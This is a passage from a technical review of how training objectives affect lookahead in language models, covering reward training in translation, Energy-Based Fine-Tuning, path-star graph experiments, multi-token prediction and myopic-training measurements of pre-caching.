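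This counters the general claim that reward doesn't matter. But gains on familiar texts were only 0.1 to 0.6 points, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest is why a constant reward could appear to do equally well in the earlier study. The larger gains on new texts are also easy to explain without lookahead, since a network can raise its BLEU score by learning the vocabulary and style of TED talks. Likelihood training on the human translations, where the network learns directly from the right words, improved the score even more.

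Sharpening can improve scores when human text guides it. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He (2020) train a network only on human-written text, without having it generate any text during training. In its simplest form, their method multiplies each word's usual update by the probability the network already gives that word, which is the same as maximizing the sum of the probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. In the "She works as" example, likelihood is highest when the network gives "an" a probability of 0.7, but the sum of probabilities is highest when the network always writes "an".

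This version raised BLEU from 14.2 to 15.0 on a task of writing questions about a passage. A second version also gives a word more weight if the next few words of the human text are predictable, so a word's update depends on later words even though the method uses no rollouts. It raised BLEU to 16.1, but next-word prediction became much worse, with perplexity rising from 29 to 158.

Pang and He justify the trade with an argument from Huszár. When a network can't match the data exactly, likelihood penalizes it heavily for giving too little probability to real text, but much less for giving probability to nonsense. Someone who only reads the network's output would want nonsense penalized more heavily than missing real text. Reward training and sharpening both move a network toward that preference, so we can't tell them apart by higher quality scores alone.

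### Hallucination on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for a benefit of minimum risk training that average scores on familiar text might hide. They trained German–English networks on medical documents and tested them on software texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. In such tests, networks often hallucinate, writing fluent English unrelated to the German. Given a subtitle that means "We found him", the likelihood-trained network wrote "Do not pass it", a phrase that would fit a medicine leaflet. After minimum risk training, it wrote "We have found it".

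Minimum risk training barely changed the BLEU score on medical text, which went from 58.9 to 58.8. On the unfamiliar texts, it raised BLEU from 11.2 to 12.0 and reduced hallucinations from 33% to 26% of translations. In a second pair of networks, trained with a slightly different likelihood loss, hallucinations fell from 35% to 29%.

To find out why, Wang and Sennrich measured the probabilities that the networks gave to correct translations and to random sentences from the medical data. The likelihood-trained network preferred the correct translation for the first few words. After that, it gave the words of both about the same probability, so once it had started a hallucination, the later words did not make the hallucination less probable relative to the correct translation. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later positions. They attribute this to the network relying more on the German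 sentence and less on the English words already written.

This also helps explain why a wider beam search can make translations worse. When the search kept 50 partial sentences instead of four, hallucinations by the likelihood-trained network rose from 33% to 39% and its BLEU score fell from 11.2 to 9.4. The wider search found sentences to which the network assigned higher probability, and many of them were hallucinations. After minimum risk training, the same widening lowered BLEU less, from 12.0 to 10.9. Looking further ahead helps only if the network's probabilities for later words are reasonable.

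These results support the idea that likelihood-trained networks rely too much on their own prefixes. They don't show whether the BLEU reward was necessary, because minimum risk training changes both the prefixes used in training and the objective.

### Energy-Based Fine-Tuning

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, March 2026) introduces Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), which comes closer to separating the two changes. EBFT trains a language model on its own rollouts but scores them by their resemblance to real text instead of their success at a task.

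In each step, the model receives the beginning of a real text and writes several continuations of eight tokens. A frozen copy of the original model then processes these continuations and the real one. Its internal activations at three depths form a long list of numbers for each continuation, called its features. Training tries to make the average features of the model's continuations match those of real continuations. Because sampling has no slope, the method uses a policy gradient, with this score for each rollout:

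score = 2 × (similarity to the real continuation) − 2 × (average similarity to the model's other continuations)

The second term keeps the model from writing the same thing every time. In the simplest case, each continuation is a single token, and two continuations have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If 70% of real texts continue with "an" and the model writes "an" 60% of the time, the average score is 2 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.2 for "an" and −0.2 for "a", so training makes "an" more likely. At 70%, both scores are zero and training stops changing the probabilities. An outcome reward that favored "an" would keep raising its probability toward 100%.

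With rich enough features, the EBFT loss has the same optimum as next-token likelihood, which is the distribution of the real text. Unlike likelihood training, EBFT uses rollouts. Outcome reward also uses rollouts but has a different optimum.

Jelassi and colleagues compared all three methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using 100,000 programming problems with solutions. For outcome reward, a program checked whether the generated code passed every test. The table gives each method's best average results on coding benchmarks and its next-token loss on solutions held out from training.

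| Method | Solved with greedy generation | Solved in 16 samples | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Likelihood | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |
| Outcome reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |

EBFT improved on likelihood training by about as much as outcome reward did, although it used no information about whether any program worked. In this experiment, then, training on rollouts didn't need a reward for success to improve problem-solving. The last column reflects the difference in targets, with outcome reward more than doubling the base model's loss on real solutions.

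Reward training beat EBFT on some measures. When both methods started from a likelihood-trained checkpoint, the model trained on outcome reward solved 52.9% of problems with a single random sample, compared with 50.8% for EBFT. In translation, a small Llama model trained on a BLEU reward from such a checkpoint scored 19.5 on BLEU with greedy generation, compared with 18.5 for EBFT. EBFT scored higher on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality that neither method trained on. As with MIXER, reward training worked best on the metric used as the reward.

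Surprisingly, EBFT achieved a lower next-token loss than training on that loss directly, reaching about 0.25 even without a likelihood term in its objective. Jelassi and colleagues explain that the EBFT loss approximates a sequence-level version of likelihood when the model is already close to the data. Since the two objectives share an optimum, the likelihood-trained model must have fallen short of the best held-out loss it could reach. Every method made two passes over the data, but EBFT also generates and scores rollouts, so its passes take more computation.

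The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of rollouts, because EBFT also replaces exact tokens with features and gives each token credit for up to seven later ones. Its advantage over likelihood training, measured by how well the features match, grew for continuations much longer than eight tokens, which suggests that training on short rollouts can improve long ones. The feature mismatch also grows with length. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, a blog post about the method, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) present that growth as a failure of likelihood training. They are more careful in their paper, where they note that even a perfect model would show some increase because longer continuations vary more.

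In the largest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters, EBFT raised the score on one benchmark from about 55% to 69%. The paper reports no comparison with outcome reward at that size.

### Whether anyone measured lookahead

None of these studies measured lookahead inside the network that generates the text. BLEU, ROUGE and unit tests score finished output, and the feature network in EBFT processes continuations that already exist. Wang and Sennrich's word-by-word probabilities show only how a network responds to a given prefix.

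*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) looks inside networks, including ones trained with minimum risk training, to measure how much each prediction depends on the source sentence and how much on the words already written. Both come before the predicted word, so neither measurement shows whether the network represents words it has yet to write.

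Translation is also a poor task for finding such representations. The source sentence already contains most of what the later words must express, so a network can often choose a good next word by consulting the source instead of planning the rest of its own sentence. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the likelihood-trained network left "two senate" out of a phrase about foreign policy assistants, and minimum risk training restored it. They describe the new translation as more consistent at the sentence level, but closer attention to the Chinese text would produce the same correction.

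## Small tasks where next-token training fails to learn lookahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a more direct test of lookahead than translation. In their task, a model can reliably get the first step of the answer right only by working out where that step leads. A few lines of code can solve the task, but models trained on next-token likelihood did no better than guessing. Researchers have since disagreed about whether next-token training or the task itself caused the failure.

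### The path-star task

Several chains of numbered nodes, called arms, lead away from one start node. The model has to write the path from the start to a goal node at the end of one arm. Here is a case with two arms:

```
7 → 3 → 9 → 4
7 → 1 → 5 → 8
```

The model doesn't see this picture. It gets the connections as pairs in random order, then the start and the goal:

5 8 | 7 3 | 9 4 | 7 1 | 3 9 | 1 5 | start 7, goal 8

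The right answer is 7 1 5 8. The only hard step is choosing what follows 7, which connects to both 3 and 1. One way to choose is to follow each arm to its end. An easier way is to work backward from the goal, which never involves a choice because each node has only one predecessor. The node before 8 is 5, the node before 5 is 1, and the node before 1 is 7. Once the model has written 1, it can complete the path by looking up one connection at a time.

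In these tasks, looking ahead would help the model predict the very next token. The prompt fully determines the first step, so a model that gets it wrong has not reached the lowest possible next-token loss.

### How the failure comes about

During training, the model predicts 5 from the prompt and the true prefix "7 1". It only has to find the pair that begins with 1 and copy the other number. It can then predict 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

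Once the model predicts 5 and 8 with near certainty, their loss terms are close to zero and barely change the parameters. If the model still gives 3 and 1 equal probability, its loss on that step is ln 2, or 0.69. To reduce this loss in a way that works on new graphs, it has to learn a chain of backward lookups, but it gets feedback only on the final result and not on intermediate steps such as finding 5 from 8.

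A partly correct chain doesn't help either, because one wrong lookup usually leads to an arbitrary node. If training had to pick each of four lookups from ten candidate operations, there would be 10,000 combinations, and only one would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a conceptual argument, not a formal proof. They also list exceptions, such as a model that tends to repeat the same operation at every step, which would have only ten options to try.

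*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the task with parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Once a model has fully learned the cheat, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity. Parity also gives no credit for a partial solution, since a rule that ignores one random bit is right only half the time.

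### Results and controls

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. They gave each model 200,000 training graphs, with node numbers drawn from 100 values, then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with five arms of length 5, counting the start node, the three models found the right path 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of the time, where guessing gives 20%, even though they had fitted the training graphs perfectly. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes over the data did not help.

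The table shows GPT-2 Large's accuracy on new graphs, in percent, for ordinary training and three variations.

| Training | 2 arms of length 5 | 2 arms of length 20 | 5 arms of length 5 | 10 arms of length 5 | 20 arms of length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First step only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
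| Without the true prefix | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Path written backward | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

To check for the cheat, the experimenters forced a random first step and let each model continue. On every graph except the one with twenty arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. On the twenty-arm graph, they did not fit even the training data well. When the experimenters supplied the correct first step, a small transformer also completed paths of 40 nodes with high accuracy, so compounding errors do not explain the failure.

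When the path is written backward, training still uses teacher forcing and the next-token loss, but each target now takes only one lookup. GPT-2 Large got almost every path right with this format, so the network can do the individual lookups and next-token training can teach them.

To train without the true prefix, the experimenters replaced the answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens. The model then had to predict the whole path from the prompt, without using earlier answer tokens to predict later ones. GPT-2 Large learned four of six graph shapes this way. On the graph with five arms of length 5, its accuracy rose first for the later nodes, as one would expect if it worked backward from the goal. But the small transformer learned only the easiest graph, and Mamba learned none.

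GPT-2 Large still did no better than chance when trained on the first step alone, which removes the later targets. Removing the cheat is therefore not enough for the model to find the solution. The later targets contain information the model needs, but with the cheat it can fit them without learning from them.

For the same reason, an outcome reward on the finished path would not help by itself. Suppose a model has perfected the cheat and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Its expected reward on a graph equals p, the probability it assigns to the right first step, so the policy gradient is the ordinary next-token gradient for that step multiplied by p. The reward therefore adds no information about the lookups in between.

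Reward could help more if the model could write notes before answering, because it might learn to write the path backward in those notes. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses star graphs to study planning inside the network. It avoids reinforcement learning because that training usually lets a model put its reasoning into intermediate text.

### Changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the broader case against next-token training is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". In 2024, Frydenlund proved that an ordinary transformer can express a solution whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length. The transformer can link each node to the one before it, then to the one two back, then to the one four back, doubling the distance at each stage. The 2025 paper shows that small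 transformers can also learn the task after modest changes to the training data.

Without those changes, Frydenlund's models failed too, even with two arms of length 5 and new graphs generated throughout training. They succeeded on small graphs when the prompt could name any node on the correct arm instead of always the last one. In the example, a prompt that names 1 already contains the first step, one that names 5 requires one backward lookup, and one that names 8 requires two. The model can learn the short cases first and build on them. Training on arms of different lengths worked for the same reason.

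Both versions keep the true prefix, so the model can still cheat on the later steps. Frydenlund concludes that the cheat is only part of the problem and that the original task is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself. Other successful changes include hiding or replacing parts of the true prefix. Training on branching trees and then testing on plain arms also works, even though training directly on plain arms fails.

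None of these methods kept working as the graphs grew, even though the largest had only five arms or a length of 15. Results also depended heavily on the setup. Naming any node on the arm worked well with fresh graphs but succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs in a setup close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's original.

One of Frydenlund's negative results casts doubt on whether the task measures planning. Before answering, the model had to list the first node of every arm together with its last node, which requires no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The models learned to identify and sort the first nodes but couldn't match each one with its last node. They lacked the ability to trace several connections within a single prediction. Lookahead inside a network often needs that ability, but a model could have it and still be bad at weighing options.

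In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) got ordinary next-token models to learn the original task without changing the graphs or the answers. They generated new graphs throughout training and applied the loss to the list of connections as well as the path, much as pretraining applies it to every token of a document. When they applied the loss only to the path, the models needed far more examples. This may explain why generating new graphs was not enough for Frydenlund, whose models were also much smaller.

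Even so, the number of graphs required rose steeply with graph size, and some runs reached the limit of 50 million graphs without succeeding. Diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, needed far fewer graphs and filled in the path from the goal backward. Their advantage disappeared when next-token models could also write the path backward, and when both kinds of model had to predict only the first step. Next-token training can therefore learn lookahead on this task, but it does so slowly, in large part because the model has to write the hardest token first.

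### When the graph is in the weights

In all these experiments, each prompt contains a new graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead had the model memorize one very large graph. In some training examples, the model was given a node and had to output a neighbor. In others, it was given the end of an arm and had to output the path to it. The test used arms whose connections the model had seen individually but never as a complete path.

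Next-token training now succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of six to ten steps. It often succeeded even when the loss on the paths covered only the first step, the setting where GPT-2 Large had done no better than chance. Accuracy reached 100% in the best cases.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by looking at the vectors that represent the nodes inside the network. Nodes on the same arm end up with similar vectors, so the model can find the right first step by picking the neighbor of the start whose vector is most like the goal's. This takes one comparison instead of a chain of up to ten lookups. The models failed when the researchers froze the vectors so that training couldn't change them.

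This arrangement also appears when the model trains only on single connections and never on paths. It is still unclear why, since the networks are large enough to store the connections as a lookup table, and in small test cases training finds such a table within two steps but takes about a hundred to find the more useful arrangement.

A next-token model can therefore anticipate a distant result without simulating the steps that lead there. For example, a model that has read many descriptions of a rail network might know which line leads to a faraway station without tracing the stops. This works for facts that stay the same across many texts, but not for a puzzle whose connections first appear in the prompt.

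### More targets from the same text

Another response is to keep training on the likelihood of existing text but have the model predict more than the next token at each position. The simplest version, multi-token prediction, adds separate outputs for the second token ahead, the third and so on. At test time, the model uses only the ordinary next-token output.

Suppose the correct arm is 7 1 5 8 2, with 2 as the goal. With one extra output, the model must also predict 5 when the path so far is 7, and 8 when the path so far is 7 1. Working backward from 2, finding 8 takes one lookup, finding 5 takes two, and finding the first step, 1, takes three. The extra targets therefore provide the easier cases that ordinary training lacks, although the model could also reach 8 by going forward twice from 1.

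Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two arms of length 5. With 500,000 training graphs, training to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy, while next-token training stayed at 50%. They also tried trees that branch at every step, where the true prefix never reveals the next node. Next-token training began to learn these, and improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token training was still better in most settings, so blocking the cheat is not its only benefit.

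Huang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified two-layer transformer and arms of length 3, the extra output helps by giving the first layer its own training signal, from which it learns to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the node before the goal. Under ordinary training, each layer's progress depends on the other's, so neither gets a clear signal. A larger transformer, trained on five arms of length 5, developed a similar attention pattern.

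Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025), in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, found that separate outputs solved graphs with two arms of length 5 but no larger graphs. Their alternative, joint multi-token prediction, predicts each later token from the model's internal state and the true tokens in between. In the example, a small extra layer predicts 5 from the state after 7 and the true token 1. This layer has no access to the list of connections, so it can't look up the pair 1 5, and the state after 7 must already contain the rest of the information needed to predict 5.

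In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its own later internal states as well as the next token. During training, a small second network takes the transformer's state after 7 and the true next token, 1, and predicts the transformer's state after both. Teoh and colleagues prove that if these predictions and the next-token probabilities are all exact, each state contains everything in the text so far that matters for predicting the rest. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can always look back at earlier tokens.

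The results depend on the training data as well as the method. Ahn and colleagues generated new graphs for every batch and used 50 possible node numbers, while Teoh and colleagues kept the original 200,000 graphs and 100 node numbers. The table also includes the Belief State Transformer, which adds a second network that reads the text backward.

| Method | Training graphs | 2 arms of length 10 | 5 arms of length 5 | 7 arms of length 7 |
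|---|---|---|---|---|
| No true prefix (pretrained GPT-2 Large) | 200,000 fixed | 98.8% | 99.0% | not reported |
| Belief State Transformer | 200,000 fixed | solved | solved | begins to fail |
| Next-latent prediction | 200,000 fixed | close to 100% | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| Separate outputs | fresh every batch | failed | failed | not reported |
| Joint prediction | fresh every batch | solved | solved | below 100% |

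When Teoh and colleagues ran joint prediction on the fixed graphs, it did not solve all three shapes, so part of its earlier success came from the easier setup.

In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025) insert extra tokens called registers into the training text. Each register is trained to predict a token several positions ahead. The ordinary tokens can't attend to the registers, so removing the registers after training doesn't change how the model generates text. When fine-tuned this way on Bachmann and Nagarajan's setup, GPT-2 Large solved several of the graph shapes.

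Other likelihood-based methods change what the model predicts, or in what order. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), learning the order in which later tokens will appear was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy on five arms of length 5. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model also solves the task after learning to fill in randomly hidden tokens in any order. Thankaraj and colleagues keep the next-token loss but insert a later node from the path into the training text as a subgoal. On two arms of length 10, a model trained this way could write its own subgoal and then complete the path.

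These methods mostly change training, not generation. The latent lookahead method in *Thinking into the Future* changes both. Before writing a token, the model feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps, and it is trained to predict the coming tokens during those steps. The paper doesn't test path-star graphs, but the method raised accuracy on standard Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%. A control model that took the same number of extra steps without being trained to predict future tokens during them stayed at 12.5%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

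None of these methods uses a reward, and most train entirely on existing correct answers. They are strong evidence that a model can learn lookahead without outcome reward. But they still teach anticipation or storage, because if the training paths led somewhere other than the goal, the model would learn to go there instead.

### How far the task resembles ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same structure. In their example, Bob turns on his friend Alex and loses the fight, then reveals that he is a double agent who failed on purpose. The author had to plan the secret before writing the betrayal. During training, a model is given the betrayal before it predicts the explanation, so it may learn to explain twists without learning to prepare them. They predict that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them. They did not test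 this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

Several features of pretraining make a complete failure less likely. The loss covers every token of a document, including the setup of a problem. The text is far more varied than graphs of a single shape, and it contains short dependencies as well as long ones. Choosing "an" before "engineer" requires looking one word ahead, while a clue in a detective story may matter two hundred pages later. Many facts also recur across documents, so a model can store them in its weights. Each of these features resembles a change that made path-finding learnable or reduced the number of examples needed.

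The poor scaling is harder to dismiss, because a model could learn common short-range lookahead and still miss rare long-range cases if the number of examples needed rises as steeply with dependency length in text as it does in these graphs. Fine-tuning on a small set of questions and answers also resembles the original task more than pretraining does, because developers often compute the loss only on the answers and train on the same examples several times.

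The measured effects on real text are modest. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on multiple-choice and similar benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, but it made next-token prediction slightly worse, raising perplexity from 10.5 to 10.9. Ahn and colleagues also found a slightly higher next-token loss with joint prediction. The loss may be higher because storing information for later tokens uses some of the network's limited capacity.

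Most of those benchmarks ask the model to choose between given answers, so they may miss improvements in planning. The gains are larger on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models with ordinary training solved 33.1% of problems, while those trained with next-latent prediction solved up to 58.7%. Teoh and colleagues found that most arithmetic errors came in the last equation, where a model that had chosen badly earlier would write a false result to match the target.

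Gerontopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to write out solutions to school math word problems. Registers raised the accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 38.9% to 42.1%, and that of the larger Llama 3 8B from 66.4% to 67.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning with about twice as much computation did not produce the same gain. Richer targets therefore help somewhat when a model has to write its own solution, but the gains in these language results are much smaller than the jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on path-star graphs.

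## Training with the gradient from later tokens removed

Many of the methods that solved path-star graphs added training targets so that a model would store more information about later tokens. Ordinary pretraining already encourages a model to store some of this information, because the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Researchers can block that part of the gradient, train the same kind of network and measure how much worse it predicts.

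### How a later loss reaches earlier computation

At every layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the text. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It compares a later position's query with the earlier keys and averages the earlier values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match best. The prediction at position 10 can therefore depend on numbers computed at position 3. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each parameter should change, follows the same path in reverse.

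Let Lⱼ be the loss on predicting the token after position j. All positions share one set of parameters θ, but suppose for a moment that each has its own copy θᵢ. The gradient of the total loss is then a double sum:

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

Terms with j < i are zero because no position can read later ones. For three positions, the terms are:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
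|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | diagonal | off-diagonal | off-diagonal |
| Computation at position 2 | zero | diagonal | off-diagonal |
| Computation at position 3 | zero | zero | diagonal |

The diagonal terms improve each position's own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, where j > i, change earlier computation to improve later predictions. A text with 64 positions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but these counts are a poor guide to the terms' influence. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) added up each group at checkpoints throughout the training of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and found that the diagonal part of the gradient was consistently larger.

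None of these off-diagonal terms passes through a token the model outputs, because teacher forcing supplies the true token. They therefore train the model to store information for later positions but not to choose tokens for their effects, so pretraining remains consequence-blind. The policy gradient also contains off-diagonal terms, because the log-probability of each sampled token depends on earlier hidden states. Outcome reward therefore keeps the incentive to store information that pretraining already provides, and adds credit for the choice of tokens.

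### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Researchers often find that a hidden state contains information that helps predict later tokens. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature because it will help later predictions, even though it doesn't help the present one. In breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the present prediction happen to help later ones too. For example, working out that "bank" means the side of a river helps predict both the next word and a word two sentences later.

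Wu and colleagues separate the two by removing the off-diagonal terms, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their losses no longer adjust the computation that produced those states. Suppose that storing a fact raises the present loss by 0.01 and lowers a later loss by 0.50. Ordinary training favors storing the fact because the total loss falls by 0.49, while myopic training counts only the 0.01 increase and favors dropping it.

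Formally, parameters θ̃ are myopic if θ = θ̃ minimizes

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

where the earlier positions keep θ̃ and only the position making the prediction uses θ. The myopia gap is the lowest total loss of any myopic model minus the lowest total loss of any model. A gap near zero supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It would not show that the model never anticipates later tokens, because the diagonal terms still encourage any lookahead that improves the present prediction.

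Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms reaches a myopic solution, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which real networks don't have. In practice, the measured gap is the difference between two training runs.

A small gap could also hide a large tradeoff. If storage worsened predictions by 0.50 at present positions and improved them by 0.52 at later ones, the gap would be only 0.02, even though the model was devoting much of its capacity to storage. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure a local myopia bonus. They freeze an ordinary model and train a second network that reads the frozen model's hidden states at all earlier positions. No later position reads the second network's states, so it can use all its capacity for the present prediction. The bonus is how much better it predicts than the ordinary model.

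### Tasks that require storage

Wu and colleagues first built a task where storage should matter a great deal. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a bit that is 1 with probability p. The correct output is x if the bit is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if the bit is 1.

A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10x) for each position's own number in the first layer and adding the previous ten results in the second. But the sine of a position's own number never helps with that position's output. If the first layer doesn't store the sines, the second has to compute all ten from the raw numbers at once.

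The table gives the loss divided by p, since only a fraction p of positions need the sum. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| p | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Chance that no later position needs a given sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0% |

With myopic training, the model did little or no better than if it had always answered zero. Ordinary training taught it to store the sines even when nine out of ten would go unused. Wu and colleagues confirmed that it stored them by recovering sin(10x) from its first layer with a linear formula. The formula could not have computed sin(10x) from x, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

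Multiplication is a less artificial case. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on 10 million multiplication problems using numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote the digits in reverse and filled the empty places with zeros, so with four places 73 became "3 7 0 0". Models trained either way could multiply two four-digit numbers. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the model with ordinary training got 99% of the answers exactly right, while the model with myopic training got 26%.

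The filler zeros are easy to predict, so the model has spare computation at those positions. To test whether it uses this computation to work out the product, Wu and colleagues trained new models on numbers of up to five digits, padded to either five or ten places. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved, but the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit problems fell from 39% to 5%. This fits the idea that a model learns to work on the product while processing the zeros only under ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model got worse because longer inputs made the relevant digits harder to find.

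Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, compared two tasks, only one of which needs preparation. In both, a two-layer model reads ten random symbols and then answers. When the answer was the most common symbol, myopic models were right every time. When it was the symbol that most often followed "A", they were right 76% of the time, compared with 99% for ordinary models. The second task requires each position to record whether the previous symbol was "A", which doesn't help predict the next random symbol.

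Rofin and colleagues identify a third way such features can arise, which they call circuit sharing. Because all positions use the same parameters, a feature that helps at position 12 will usually appear at position 5 as well, even if no gradient connects the two. Later positions can then read it. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient and also gave the first ten positions their own parameters, the models represented the needed features least reliably. A myopic model with shared parameters therefore stores some information that is useful to later positions without being trained to do so, and the myopia gap does not count this.

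### The gap on ordinary text

In their experiment on ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset built from web searches. They cut each passage to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Second network reading the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
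| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, which lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from about 3.8% to 3.3%. Access to earlier positions reduces the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model gets 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, from hidden states that training never adjusted for later use. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model loses little accuracy on its immediate prediction by storing information for later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens at this model size.

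The small gap varies with position in the text. On a sample from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one for the first few tokens, when it had few earlier tokens to draw on and could use all its capacity to predict the next one. It fell behind as the preceding text grew longer. The gap might therefore be larger in long documents, where a model can use a stored fact thousands of tokens later, but passages of 64 tokens are too short to show this.

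### Whether the gap grows with model size

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. Wu and colleagues describe pre-caching in the largest model as no longer negligible and suggest that such models plan for the future in a way that small ones can't. The test measures only the value of stored information, so "plan" is a strong word for this result.

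The trend is also less certain than it would be if the models had been trained from scratch. Wu and colleagues didn't have enough data to pretrain the larger models, so they started all the Pythia runs from ordinary checkpoints, which had already learned to store information. They then trained the models further, with or without the off-diagonal terms, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The measured gap is too small if the myopic versions kept some of their old storage, and too large if myopic training damaged features the model relied on and left no time to build replacements. The smallest models also made only about 20,000 updates, with batches of 512 sequences, while the largest made about 156,000, with batches of 64 and a lower learning rate. Some of the growth in the gap could come from these differences.

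Earlier informal experiments showed the same trend. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained at the AI safety company Conjecture. Each pair used the same data, and the experimenters tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. Myopic training reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The post gives no figures and advises readers not to treat the runs as strong evidence.

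Rofin and colleagues repeated myopic training in 2026 with four-layer networks, much smaller than GPT-2. They trained them on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs of each kind, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, so model size alone doesn't determine it.

The two studies may also have blocked different parts of the gradient. In Wu and colleagues' method, the loss at a later token can still train the parameters that turn an earlier hidden state into a key and a value. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after that step, so those parameters would learn only from each token's attention to itself. Their myopic models may therefore have been worse at using earlier tokens as well as at preparing for later ones. These models were also trained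 for only 1,000 updates.

Rofin and colleagues could recover parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well from models trained with the gradient blocked as from ordinary models. In the ordinary model, the off-diagonal terms mattered more for a feature that recorded how far into the story a token was.

### Separate places for storing and predicting

Two architectures from 2026 provide related evidence at other sizes. In an ordinary transformer, the same hidden state both predicts the next token and stores information for later ones. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave each token a second slot, so that one slot mainly stores information and the other predicts. They trained on 20 billion tokens of web text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Because the second slot adds computation, they also trained a control that has both slots but uses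 one of them for both jobs.

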